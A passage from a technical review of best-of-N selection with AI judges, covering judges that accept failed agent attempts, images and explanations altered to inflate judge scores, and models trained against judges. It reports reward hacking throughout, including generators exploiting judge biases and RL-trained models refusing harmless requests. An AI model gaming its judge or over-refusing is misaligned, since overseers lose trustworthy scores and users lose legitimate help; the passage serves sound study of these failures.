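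The usual methods for making a judge more careful helped only a little. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 44% of failures without step-by-step reasoning and 47% with it. A majority vote over eight verdicts raised this only to 48%, because a vote can't correct an error that the judge makes more often than not. Adding criteria written for the benchmark gave 53%, and using the model's built-in reasoning mode gave 55%. The bias toward accepting failures also appeared when the agent and judge came from different model families, and it was worse for trajectories from stronger agents.

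Unfamiliar input may not be the cause. Andrade and colleagues suspect that models trained on human ratings fail to distinguish what is true from what pleases a rater, but they did not test this. They found that the judges usually had knowledge of what a good attempt should look like but failed to apply it once they were given the agent's work.

Their remedy, self-grounded verification, uses this in two steps. The judge first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt would involve. It then receives the whole trajectory and its own description, and gives a verdict. For the shopping task, the judge would write that the agent should compare prices, and only then receive the trajectory of an agent that didn't. Doing both steps in a single response works less well, because the model fits its description to the attempt it is judging.

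| Judge | Successes accepted: usual → two steps | Failures flagged: usual → two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

All five judges rejected a few more successes. Some of those rejections are defensible. For example, if the first search result happens to be the cheapest, the checking script passes an agent that never looked at the other prices, while a stricter judge rejects the agent.

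Andrade and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to prompt the agent to continue when its work was incomplete, rather than to choose among finished attempts. On VisualWebArena, the success rate was 45% without a judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step version. On OSWorld, the rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. The ordinary judge added little because approving a flawed attempt doesn't prompt the agent to continue.

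### What the Fara-7B verifier's error rates mean

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small computer-use model from Microsoft, trained on 145,603 trajectories that other agents produced and a verifier accepted. The verifier combines three model judges. One reads only text and checks whether the actions and final answer fit the task. Another writes a list of criteria, scores the attempt against it, and requires more than 80% of the points. The last picks out the most relevant screenshots and checks the answer against them.

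The verifier agreed with people 83.3% of the time, with a reported false positive rate of 16.7% and a false negative rate of 18.4%. Awadallah and colleagues don't define these two rates, and the three numbers are hard to reconcile under the usual definitions, in which the false positive rate covers only failed attempts and the false negative rate only successful ones. The verifier would then have agreed with people on 83.3% of failures and 81.6% of successes. Even allowing for rounding, its overall agreement could be 83.3% only if no more than about 6% of attempts had succeeded.

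The numbers are more consistent if 16.7% is the share of *accepted* attempts that had failed. In that case, about 48% of the attempts succeeded, and the false positive rate in the usual sense was about 15%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from some of the same Microsoft researchers, calculates a false positive rate this way. It re-examined 30 attempts that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, judged 8 of them to be failures, and reported a false positive rate of 0.27, though its main tables use the usual definition.

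Other automatic judges overrated Fara-7B more clearly. On WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, the benchmark's standard GPT-4o judge gave the model a success rate of 73.5%, while hired human annotators put the rate at 62%.

### How over-approval limits selection

These error rates can be used to calculate the ceiling for verifiers that accept or reject, which is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts succeed and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 50% of failures. Even with unlimited sampling, the success rate then reaches only 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35), or about 44%. Five attempts already give 43%, so a larger pool would add almost nothing. With the Fara verifier's published rates, the ceiling is about 68% under the usual reading and about 70% under the alternative, so the uncertain definition makes little difference here.

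Two studies from 2026 report rates for newer judges. Rosset and colleagues compared verifiers with human labels on 106 attempts by Fara-7B at web tasks. Their own system, the Universal Verifier, runs on GPT-5.2. It writes its criteria before seeing the attempt, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash both as an ordinary judge and inside a system that gathers its own evidence, for instance by opening a file to check whether the agent's edits were saved. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the system gives no verdict, which counts here as a rejection.

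The table applies a 30% success rate to all of them. The error rates come from verdicts on single attempts, so the ceilings are calculated rather than measured in actual selection.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 88% | 60% | 39% |
| Assumed over-approving judge | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash on OSWorld | 75% | 28% | 54% |
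| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 63% |
| Fara-7B verifier | 82% | 17% | 68% |
| VeriCUA on OSWorld | 71% | 14% | 69% |
| GPT-5, two steps | 85% | 13% | 74% |
| Universal Verifier | 69% | 8% | 79% |

False positives usually lower the ceiling more than missed successes do, so the judges with the highest ceilings are not the ones that recognise the most successes. Overall agreement with people can therefore understate how much a stricter judge helps selection. On a second set of 140 attempts, Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge. The false positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, while the share of successes it missed rose from 24% to 44%. They call the overall improvement modest, which it was by their measure of agreement with people, but at a 30% success rate the ceiling would rise from 42% to 71%.

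A low false positive rate is less reassuring when successes are rare. Only about one in six of the 106 attempts succeeded, so even with a false positive rate of 8%, more than a third of the attempts the Universal Verifier accepted were failures according to the human labels.

The human labels may be lenient too. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but one described giving too much credit to workflows that looked mostly correct, which the models also do.

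### When errors are not spread evenly

The calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent across attempts and equally likely on every task. They also use one average success rate, which treats all tasks as equally hard. Real tasks meet none of these conditions exactly.

An agent may fail a given task the same way each time, so that the judge accepts all of its failures or none. Suppose the over-approving judge accepts every failure on half of the tasks and no failures on the other half, which still averages 50%. With unlimited attempts, the chosen attempt is correct 28% of the time on the first half and always correct on the second. The average is 64%, well above the 44% for evenly spread errors. On the first half, however, choosing from unlimited attempts does slightly worse than making a single attempt, which succeeds 30% of the time.

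Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 30%. With errors spread evenly again, the ceiling is 73% on the first half and zero on the second, or about 36% overall. A study that took one attempt per task and pooled the accepted ones would overstate this ceiling. It would still find 44% of them correct, because the judge accepts more attempts on the easier tasks.

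Judges' error rates vary between tasks. Sun and colleagues found that an ordinary Gemini 3 Flash judge accepted 15% of failed attempts on phone tasks, 25% on scientific software and 28% on desktop tasks. On a set of recorded attempts labelled by humans, its accuracy was 82.2% overall but 57.4% on the hard cases. When the judge gathered evidence, those figures rose to 87.2% and 70.4%, still a gap of 16.8 points.

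A verifier's error rate also depends on the agent it is judging. WebTailBench, the benchmark released with Fara-7B, scores attempts with the Fara verifier. Rosset and colleagues checked those scores against the Universal Verifier and found that the Fara verifier accepted 25% of failures by Fara-7B and 49% of failures by an agent built on GPT-5. Both rates are overstated because the Universal Verifier rejects about a third of attempts that people call successful. The GPT-5 agent succeeded on 40% of tasks, compared with 23% for Fara-7B. But by these figures, only about half of the accepted attempts were correct for either agent, because the Fara verifier accepted a larger share of the GPT-5 agent's failures.

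## Responses altered or trained to please the judge

An agent judge can accept failed attempts even when nobody has tried to mislead it. The risk grows if candidates fit the judge's weaknesses, whether by chance or by design.

Some such candidates enter a pool by chance. Image generators sometimes add text, borders or unusually strong colours that the prompt didn't ask for. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) reports examples in image-editing benchmarks where judges paid attention to features like these.

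Some candidates come from outside contributors. If a shopping site has a judge choose the best product photo from sellers' uploads, a seller can edit a photo to raise its score. The N × p limit on how often a rare output can win gives no protection here, because the seller can put the edited photo in the pool every time.

Overrated candidates can also become common when the generator has been trained against the judge that selects among its outputs, as in Zang and colleagues' experiment, or against a judge with similar weaknesses. Such training rewards the generator for producing whatever the judge overrates.

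This makes even small pools risky. In the rare-blind-spot example, 0.5% of answers were fluent misreadings, and accuracy was 94.5% with eight candidates. Suppose training raises that share to 10%, while 40% of answers are still correct and the other 50% are plainly wrong. Accuracy is then 0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ. It peaks at 60% with three candidates and falls to 43% with eight. With nine it is 39%, below the 40% for a single answer. (Real training may also raise the share of correct answers, which would soften the effect.)

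The main experiments on altered and trained candidates test judges or training, not best-of-N selection itself. Applying the judge tests to selection assumes that altered candidates appear in the pool and gain enough from the alteration to beat better ones. Applying the training results assumes either that the untrained generator already produces the same bad outputs sometimes, or that the pool comes from the trained generator.

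### Image changes that raise scores

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRAME, a benchmark built from 500 images that people had scored for how well they matched their prompts. The 2023 image generator DALL-E 3 made 100 images in each of five domains, such as animals and indoor scenes. The researchers changed details in some of its instructions to get poor matches as well as good ones, and the average human score was 2.57 out of 5.

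They then altered the images without adding anything the prompts asked for. For example, they changed the brightness, added black borders, drew boxes around objects, and wrote the prompt over the picture. Eight judges, none newer than early 2025, scored the original and altered images from 0 to 5. The table averages the results over the domains. The box column leaves out outdoor scenes, which had no objects to mark.

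| Judge | Original score | Brightness | Prompt text | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.63 | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.40 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.07 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.13 | +0.82 | +0.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.12 | +0.64 | +0.13 |
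| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.20 | +0.82 | −0.11 |

Prompt text raised the average score for every judge in every domain. Boxes had larger effects on some judges and none on others. Boxes raised GPT-4.1's average score for pictures of people from 1.65 to 1.90, and GPT-4o's for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05. Larger models were not reliably safer, since boxes changed the scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o more than those from their mini versions.

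The smallest effects are probably overstated. For brightness, borders and text, Hwang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the most impact on each judge in each domain. Choosing settings this way favors scores that were high by chance, as well as real effects. They don't describe doing this for the boxes, which one of them drew by hand, or for a filter that beautified faces. The filter raised the average score for four judges and lowered it for the other four. A gain of a few hundredths from brightness may therefore mean little, but gains of half a point from boxes are hard to attribute to chance.

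Hwang and colleagues also didn't have people score the altered images, so they can't rule out that some changes affected real quality. This objection is weak for prompt text, because writing a sentence across a picture makes it, if anything, a worse response to a prompt that didn't ask for text.

Warning the judge barely helped. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini to disregard superficial changes that didn't affect how well the image matched the prompt. Black borders still raised its scores by 10.1%, compared with 10.4% without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the increase to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0%, now raised them by 4.1%.

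Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that several kinds of judge were highly vulnerable to image changes designed to inflate the scores they give.

### How large a boost decides a selection

A boost of 0.1 points on a five-point scale can change which response best-of-N selects, because selection depends on the gaps between candidates for the same prompt. FRAME doesn't measure those gaps. If the scores of eight candidates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the top candidate would lead the runner-up by only 0.29 points on average.

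In that pool, a candidate picked at random wins 12.5% of the time. A boost of 0.1, about what GPT-4.1 gave for prompt text, raises its chance to 16%. A boost of 0.5, about what GPT-4o gave for boxes, raises it to 39%. Any boost breaks a tie, and ties can be common, as they were in GPT-5.6-terra's image scores.

Direct comparisons have the same weakness. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for each prompt with the same settings and had GPT-4.1 mini choose between the two, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five domains, the first set of images won no more often than the second. After the researchers altered the first set, it won more often in all four.

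Both sets of images came from the same generator, so the comparisons were probably close and a small boost could reverse the result. Candidates in a best-of-N pool are usually matched just as closely. But picking the wrong one of two nearly equal images does the user little harm. The harm is serious when the boost outweighs a real difference in quality, and the pairwise test doesn't measure how often that happened.

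### Newer judges and plausible explanations

Huang, Song and Chen ran a more careful test on newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. They used 1,196 edited images, and used other models and people to check whether their changes left the quality of the edit intact. They also measured how much each judge's ratings moved when they asked the same question again.

That noise was large, with each of GPT-5.5's three ratings moving by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 points on a ten-point scale when it rated the same edit again. Changing the brightness moved them by 0.7 to 0.9 points, no more than repetition did, which is another reason to doubt FRAME's smallest effects. An irrelevant sticker moved them by 1.1 to 2.0 points. These figures count falls as well as rises, so they show that a sticker affects the ratings but not that it helps a candidate win.

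Adding a made-up statement of majority opinion raised all three ratings for all five judges. When the judges compared two edits, swapping the display order reversed up to 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the same question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%. A candidate could therefore win a knockout tournament because of where the program displayed it.

Text can mislead a judge too, even when no adversary wrote it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of which were wrong. The judges saw each answer alone and then with a supporting explanation.

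On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain one. Using deliberate persuasion techniques in the explanation did not lower the rate further (29.9%). GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1% with plain explanations, but the rate rose for two judges, from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Explanations also raised the share of correct answers that the judges accepted from 76.7% to 87.4%, so their effect on selection depends on which candidates include an explanation. The table applies the average rates to a pool where 30% of answers are correct, using the formula for verifiers that accept or reject. The calculation assumes unlimited sampling and errors spread evenly across questions.

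| Candidates with a plain explanation | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| All | 35% |
| Only the wrong ones | 32% |
| Only the correct ones | 39% |

Adding an explanation to every candidate barely changes the judge's accuracy, but when only the wrong candidates include one, the judge does hardly better than a random pick. The fluent misreading in the bar-chart example had this kind of advantage.

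### Captioners trained against a judge

Training a model on a judge's scores can turn the judge's mild preference into an extreme habit in the model. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write image captions, which two different vision-language judges scored. It tested the captions by giving them to a language model that couldn't see the images and having it answer questions about the images.

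One judge, UnifiedReward, gave short captions higher scores, which Xing and colleagues attribute to the brief captions in its training data. During training, the captioner's output shrank to little more than the word "description", and its average score on eleven benchmarks fell from 39.9% to 38.4%. The lower score was probably measured before the full collapse, because a text-only model using the captions answered 54.9% of questions about charts, which it could hardly have done if they were empty.

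The other judge, an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave higher scores to long captions. The captioner trained on those scores added long passages unrelated to the image but still improved, to 42.5%, so a generator can exploit a judge and get better at the same time. A third captioner reached 48.3%. Its reward was the share of questions that a text-only model answered correctly from the caption, which gave it an advantage because this is close to the final test.

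Even this reward can be gamed, because a longer caption is more likely to mention whatever the questions cover. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) added a length penalty to stop captioners from padding their text.

The two judges had opposite weaknesses, which matters if one judge trains a generator and another selects among its outputs. A judge that favours length would probably score near-empty captions low, so a captioner that learned to write them from UnifiedReward might not benefit at selection. The danger is greatest when the two judges share a bias. If both favour length, the captioner would learn to pad its captions, and the selecting judge would tend to pick the most padded ones.

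### Failures in multimodal reinforcement learning

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. They sort the failures into three types:

- **Decision hacking.** The model makes the choice that the reward favours, for instance by refusing harmless requests.
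- **Evidence hacking.** The model mentions or invents visual details to earn credit for using the image, without basing its answer on them.
- **Reward-form hacking.** The model settles on a high-scoring template and repeats it whatever the input.

The study compared three rewards that a program could compute by simple rules. The outcome-only reward checked mainly whether the model had answered or refused. The answer-aware reward also measured how many words the response shared with a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward added credit for naming things on a list of the image's contents and a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

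A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was a case of hacking. The table shows the share of responses it flagged for clearly harmless or clearly risky requests.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but with the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses still scored lower than those it gave before reinforcement learning. The answer-aware reward raised the average quality score at every size, though 26.4% of the 32B model's responses got worse. Adding ambiguous requests made hacking more common under all three rewards. For the 2B model with the evidence-aware reward, the rate rose from 27.7% to 36.7%.

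The visual check worsened results at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. It only matched words, so a model could earn credit by naming objects without relating them to the request. On chart questions, Yao and colleagues instead used Qwen3-VL-235B to judge whether a response's claims agreed with the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

They conclude that a visual check helps only if it is reliable. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the task changed along with the checker. The model that checked the chart responses during training is also the study's evaluator, so part of the 1.5-point fall may come from training the responses to satisfy that model in particular.

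Not all of these failures would carry over to best-of-N. The outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and takes away 1.5 for refusing it, so best-of-N selection with this reward would pick an answer over a refusal. The excessive refusals arise because training changes the model's behaviour on all requests, and a habit that is rewarded on risky ones spreads to harmless ones.

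On ambiguous requests, the same reward gives 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, so selection would favour refusals too. Evidence hacking would also affect selection, because a response that names more objects can outscore a better response to the same request. Selection is affected only by errors like these, which rank the wrong response first within a single pool.

### Artefacts that image rewards miss

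Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness shared by several common image rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with rewards for visual appeal, objects a detector could find, and a match with the prompt. Each reward affected the images differently. HPS, a model of human preferences, led to oversaturated colours, and the object detector led to simple scenes built around the requested items.

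Under every reward, the generator also produced structural artefacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector only partly reduced the damage. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports a related problem with HPSv3, where optimisation produced a high-scoring image that violated specific requirements of its prompt.

Ratings by GPT-4o suggest that the harm depended on the starting model. When Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with HPS, its beauty rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The 1-billion-parameter version started with a much lower realism rating, which the same training raised from 0.36 to 0.45.

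Their test of the rewards themselves is more relevant to best-of-N because it compares images made for the same prompt. People sorted images into 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. The table shows how often each scorer scored each kind of image higher.

| Scorer | Clean image | Tie | Image with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
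| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Only some of these scorers are vision-language judges. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA rate image quality without using the prompt, and Grounding DINO is the object detector.

A model could detect the artefacts. Hong and colleagues tuned a prompt that asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B specifically about artefacts, and the resulting scorer preferred the clean image in 161 pairs. The other scorers mostly didn't measure such flaws, and small differences in what they did measure could decide the result. In one pair, HPS gave the clean image 0.2878 and the flawed one 0.2893.

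If a candidate pool resembles these pairs, the scorers would fail in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM usually give both images the same score, so breaking ties at random would still select many images with artefacts but wouldn't make artefacts more common. HPS performs close to chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA prefer the flawed image in about 60% of pairs, more than chance would easily explain, so selecting with either would tend to make artefacts more common than in a single draw.

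## Tests with many candidates: generated images and robot actions

Two experiments tested selection itself with pools of dozens of candidates, one using generated images and the other using simulated robot actions. Selection helped on average in both, but both also had losses that the average doesn't show, such as images that left out part of the prompt and robot actions that broke safety rules.

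### Images chosen from 96 candidates

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Each starting noise leads to a different image, so best-of-N means trying N starting noises. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, did this with FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters. They used the 200 varied prompts of a test set called DrawBench and a budget of 96 images per prompt. One of four scorers picked the winner:

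- **Aesthetic Score** predicts how highly people would rate an image's looks, without using the prompt.
- **CLIPScore** measures how well the image matches the prompt.
- **ImageReward** predicts which image people would prefer for that prompt.
- **The ensemble** ranks the images by each of the other three scores and picks the one with the best average rank.

All of these are small, specialised models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general vision-language model from 2024, graded the winners from 0 to 100 but was not used to select them.

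| Scorer used to select | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images for either looks or text match lowered the other, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. If the two were unrelated, selecting for looks would have left text match at about 0.71, so the fall suggests that FLUX's best-looking images stray from the prompt slightly more often than its other images. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the high scores that Aesthetic Score gives highly stylised pictures.

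These side effects were small, and Gemini's grade rose with every scorer. Selection caused no failure as severe as training Janus-Pro on such scores did, probably because selection leaves the generator unchanged.

The ensemble did best by Gemini's grade because it balanced the three scores instead of maximizing one. It achieved 46% of the gain in looks that came from selecting for looks alone. The equivalent figures were 55% for text match and 72% for ImageReward. An image that exploits a weakness in one scorer can't easily win on average rank if the other two rank it low.

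Gemini's grade is another proxy, though, and Ma and colleagues did not have people rate the images. For a run that used the ensemble and 64 images per prompt, they split the grade into five parts. Originality rose by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4 and accuracy to the prompt by 4.5, while visual quality rose by 0.6 and internal consistency didn't change. Most of the improvement is in the two most subjective parts, where a model's grades are hardest to check.

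### Larger pools and a vision-language judge

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, repeated the test with a different kind of generator. Infinity-2B has 2 billion parameters and builds an image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, by predicting tokens much as a language model does. They varied the size of the pool, so their results show how the side effects grow. When Aesthetic Score picked the winner on DrawBench, the scores were:

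| Images per prompt | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Most of the harm to text match had already happened with 54 images. The results show no early gain followed by a decline, although a pool of fewer than 54 might show one. ImageReward also fell, whereas it had risen slightly with FLUX, so the same scorer can have different side effects on different generators.

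The slow change after 54 images fits another of their measurements. When they generated 500 images for each prompt, the expected top score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images for all three basic scorers. Going from 1 image to 22 therefore raises the score about as much as going from 22 to 500. If the side effects grow with the score, they also increase quickly at first and then slowly.

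For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", Aesthetic Score picked an attractive image from a pool of 390, but the image had no ring. The other scorers picked images that followed the prompt better but had badly drawn hands.

Both groups also used T2I-CompBench or its successor, T2I-CompBench++, which are sets of prompts that test details such as colours, textures and positions. Automatic tools grade the images, such as a question-answering model for textures and an object detector for positions. Riise and colleagues added a vision-language judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, to check whether an image matched its prompt. The table shows the results with 64 images per prompt for FLUX and 195 for Infinity.

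| Scorer used to select | FLUX: texture | FLUX: position | Infinity: texture | Infinity: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIPScore | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | not tested | not tested | 0.72 | 0.36 |

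Selecting for looks made textures less accurate with both generators. Adding a scorer to an ensemble doesn't always make it safer, either. On FLUX, the ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories of the test, including the four not shown here. The ensemble includes Aesthetic Score, which helps with a general grade but hurts when the test measures only whether the image follows the prompt.

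The vision-language judge was much better than the other scorers at choosing images with objects in the right places, but it had no clear advantage on textures. Because other models did the grading, this is good evidence that a vision-language judge can still be useful with 195 candidates. The test covered only one pool size, so it can't show whether a smaller pool would have done better.

The judge was also slower than ImageReward, taking 0.5 seconds per image instead of 0.025. Generating an image took 0.8 seconds, so making 195 images would take 156 seconds and judging them about 98 more. The judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so many images could tie, and in a further comparison Riise and colleagues used ImageReward to break the ties.

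They also tried beam search, which scores partly generated images and continues only from the most promising ones. With 390 images and Aesthetic Score as the proxy, beam search reached 7.75, compared with 7.19 for best-of-N. CLIPScore was 0.67 for both methods, and ImageReward was higher for beam search, at 0.95. A higher proxy score therefore doesn't always come with lower scores on other metrics. Beam search can also find images that independent draws would almost never produce, so the limit on how often best-of-N can return a rare output doesn't apply to it.

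### Good images that are too much alike

Selection can also reduce variety, and a scorer that rates one image at a time can't detect this. Suppose half of a generator's pictures of huskies are close-ups of the face and half show the whole dog, and the scorer gives close-ups slightly higher scores. With eight candidates, 255 of 256 selected pictures would be close-ups. Each picture is fine, but a user who asks for a hundred pictures of huskies gets almost none that show the whole dog.

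Ma and colleagues saw something similar with SiT-XL, a generator that makes pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two image classifiers, built on the CLIP and DINO models, scored how clearly each candidate belonged to the requested class. As the number of candidates grew, individual images kept improving on the Inception Score, which rises when a separate classifier confidently recognises the images, and on precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones. But recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generated set covers, kept falling.

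A measure called FID compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. As the pool grew, FID fell at first and then rose because the loss of variety outweighed the better images, even as the Inception Score kept improving. This is inference-time reward hacking for anyone who wants a varied set, though someone who wants one picture of a husky may lose nothing.

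When Ma and colleagues instead chose each image for its effect on the FID of the whole set, FID kept improving as they searched more. This was a proof of concept, since the scorer was also the final test, but it shows that the damage came from scoring images one at a time. Searching only among small changes to one starting noise also reduced the loss of variety. On DrawBench, however, Gemini graded images from these local searches lower than images from best-of-N, whichever scorer was used.

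Using the same scorer to steer generation and to select the best output adds a different risk. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used an image classifier to steer each ImageNet picture towards the requested class during generation. If the same classifier then picked the best picture, it was choosing among images already fitted to its weaknesses. A third classifier measured the results.

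| Candidates | Same classifier steers and selects | Different classifiers steer and select |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

The advantage of a separate selector rose from 4 points to 13 as the pool grew. With four candidates, the separate selector did better than the shared classifier did with eight. Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over only two image classes, so the exact sizes may not generalize. One would expect this pattern if steering makes images that the classifier misjudges more common in the pool.

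### Robot actions chosen by a faulty simulator

A robot has to choose an action before anyone can see the full result, whereas an image generator shows its user a finished picture. The robot also makes this choice many times in one task. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the verifier predicts an action's result wrongly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*.

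Their generator was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It worked on 60 simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-Safety, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. At each decision, the program did the following:

1. It sampled N short sequences of actions, with N between 1 and 75.
2. The verifier, a physics simulator, predicted the next five steps for each sequence.
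3. A fixed rule gave each prediction a score for safety and a score for progress on the task, with equal weights.
4. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest total and then started again, up to 40 times in one episode.

The verifier was therefore neither a vision-language model nor trained on data. This allowed Khattar and colleagues to plant known errors in the simulator, run the robot in a correct copy, and use that copy to rescore each chosen action. They planted three kinds of error. The first added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

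The main measure was safe completion, meaning the robot finished the task and broke no safety rule. The table shows results over all 60 tasks, with ten episodes per task.

| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Correct simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
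| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three faulty verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier still helped a little. It achieved about half of the correct simulator's gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations, so the errors hurt safety more than task completion. Even with the correct simulator, adding candidates beyond the first few helped little, as the safe completion rate was already about 50% with five.

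The noisy positions almost removed the benefit. The chosen actions had an average predicted score of 0.190 but averaged 0.020 in the correct simulator. This resembles the earlier example of a judge with random error.

### The groups that got worse

Khattar and colleagues also report groups of tasks where larger pools did clear harm. They chose these examples after seeing the results.

| Tasks and error | N | Safe completion | Violations |
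|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks near a human, hardest level; arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level; arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can; noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana; arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The last two rows are based on ten episodes for each pool size. In the soda task, successes fell from five to one. If pool size made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 14% of the time, and among dozens of tasks some would show it by chance. Other groups of tasks improved with larger pools. With noisy positions, for instance, safe completion near a human at the hardest level rose from 48% to 56% when the pool grew from 30 to 75 candidates.

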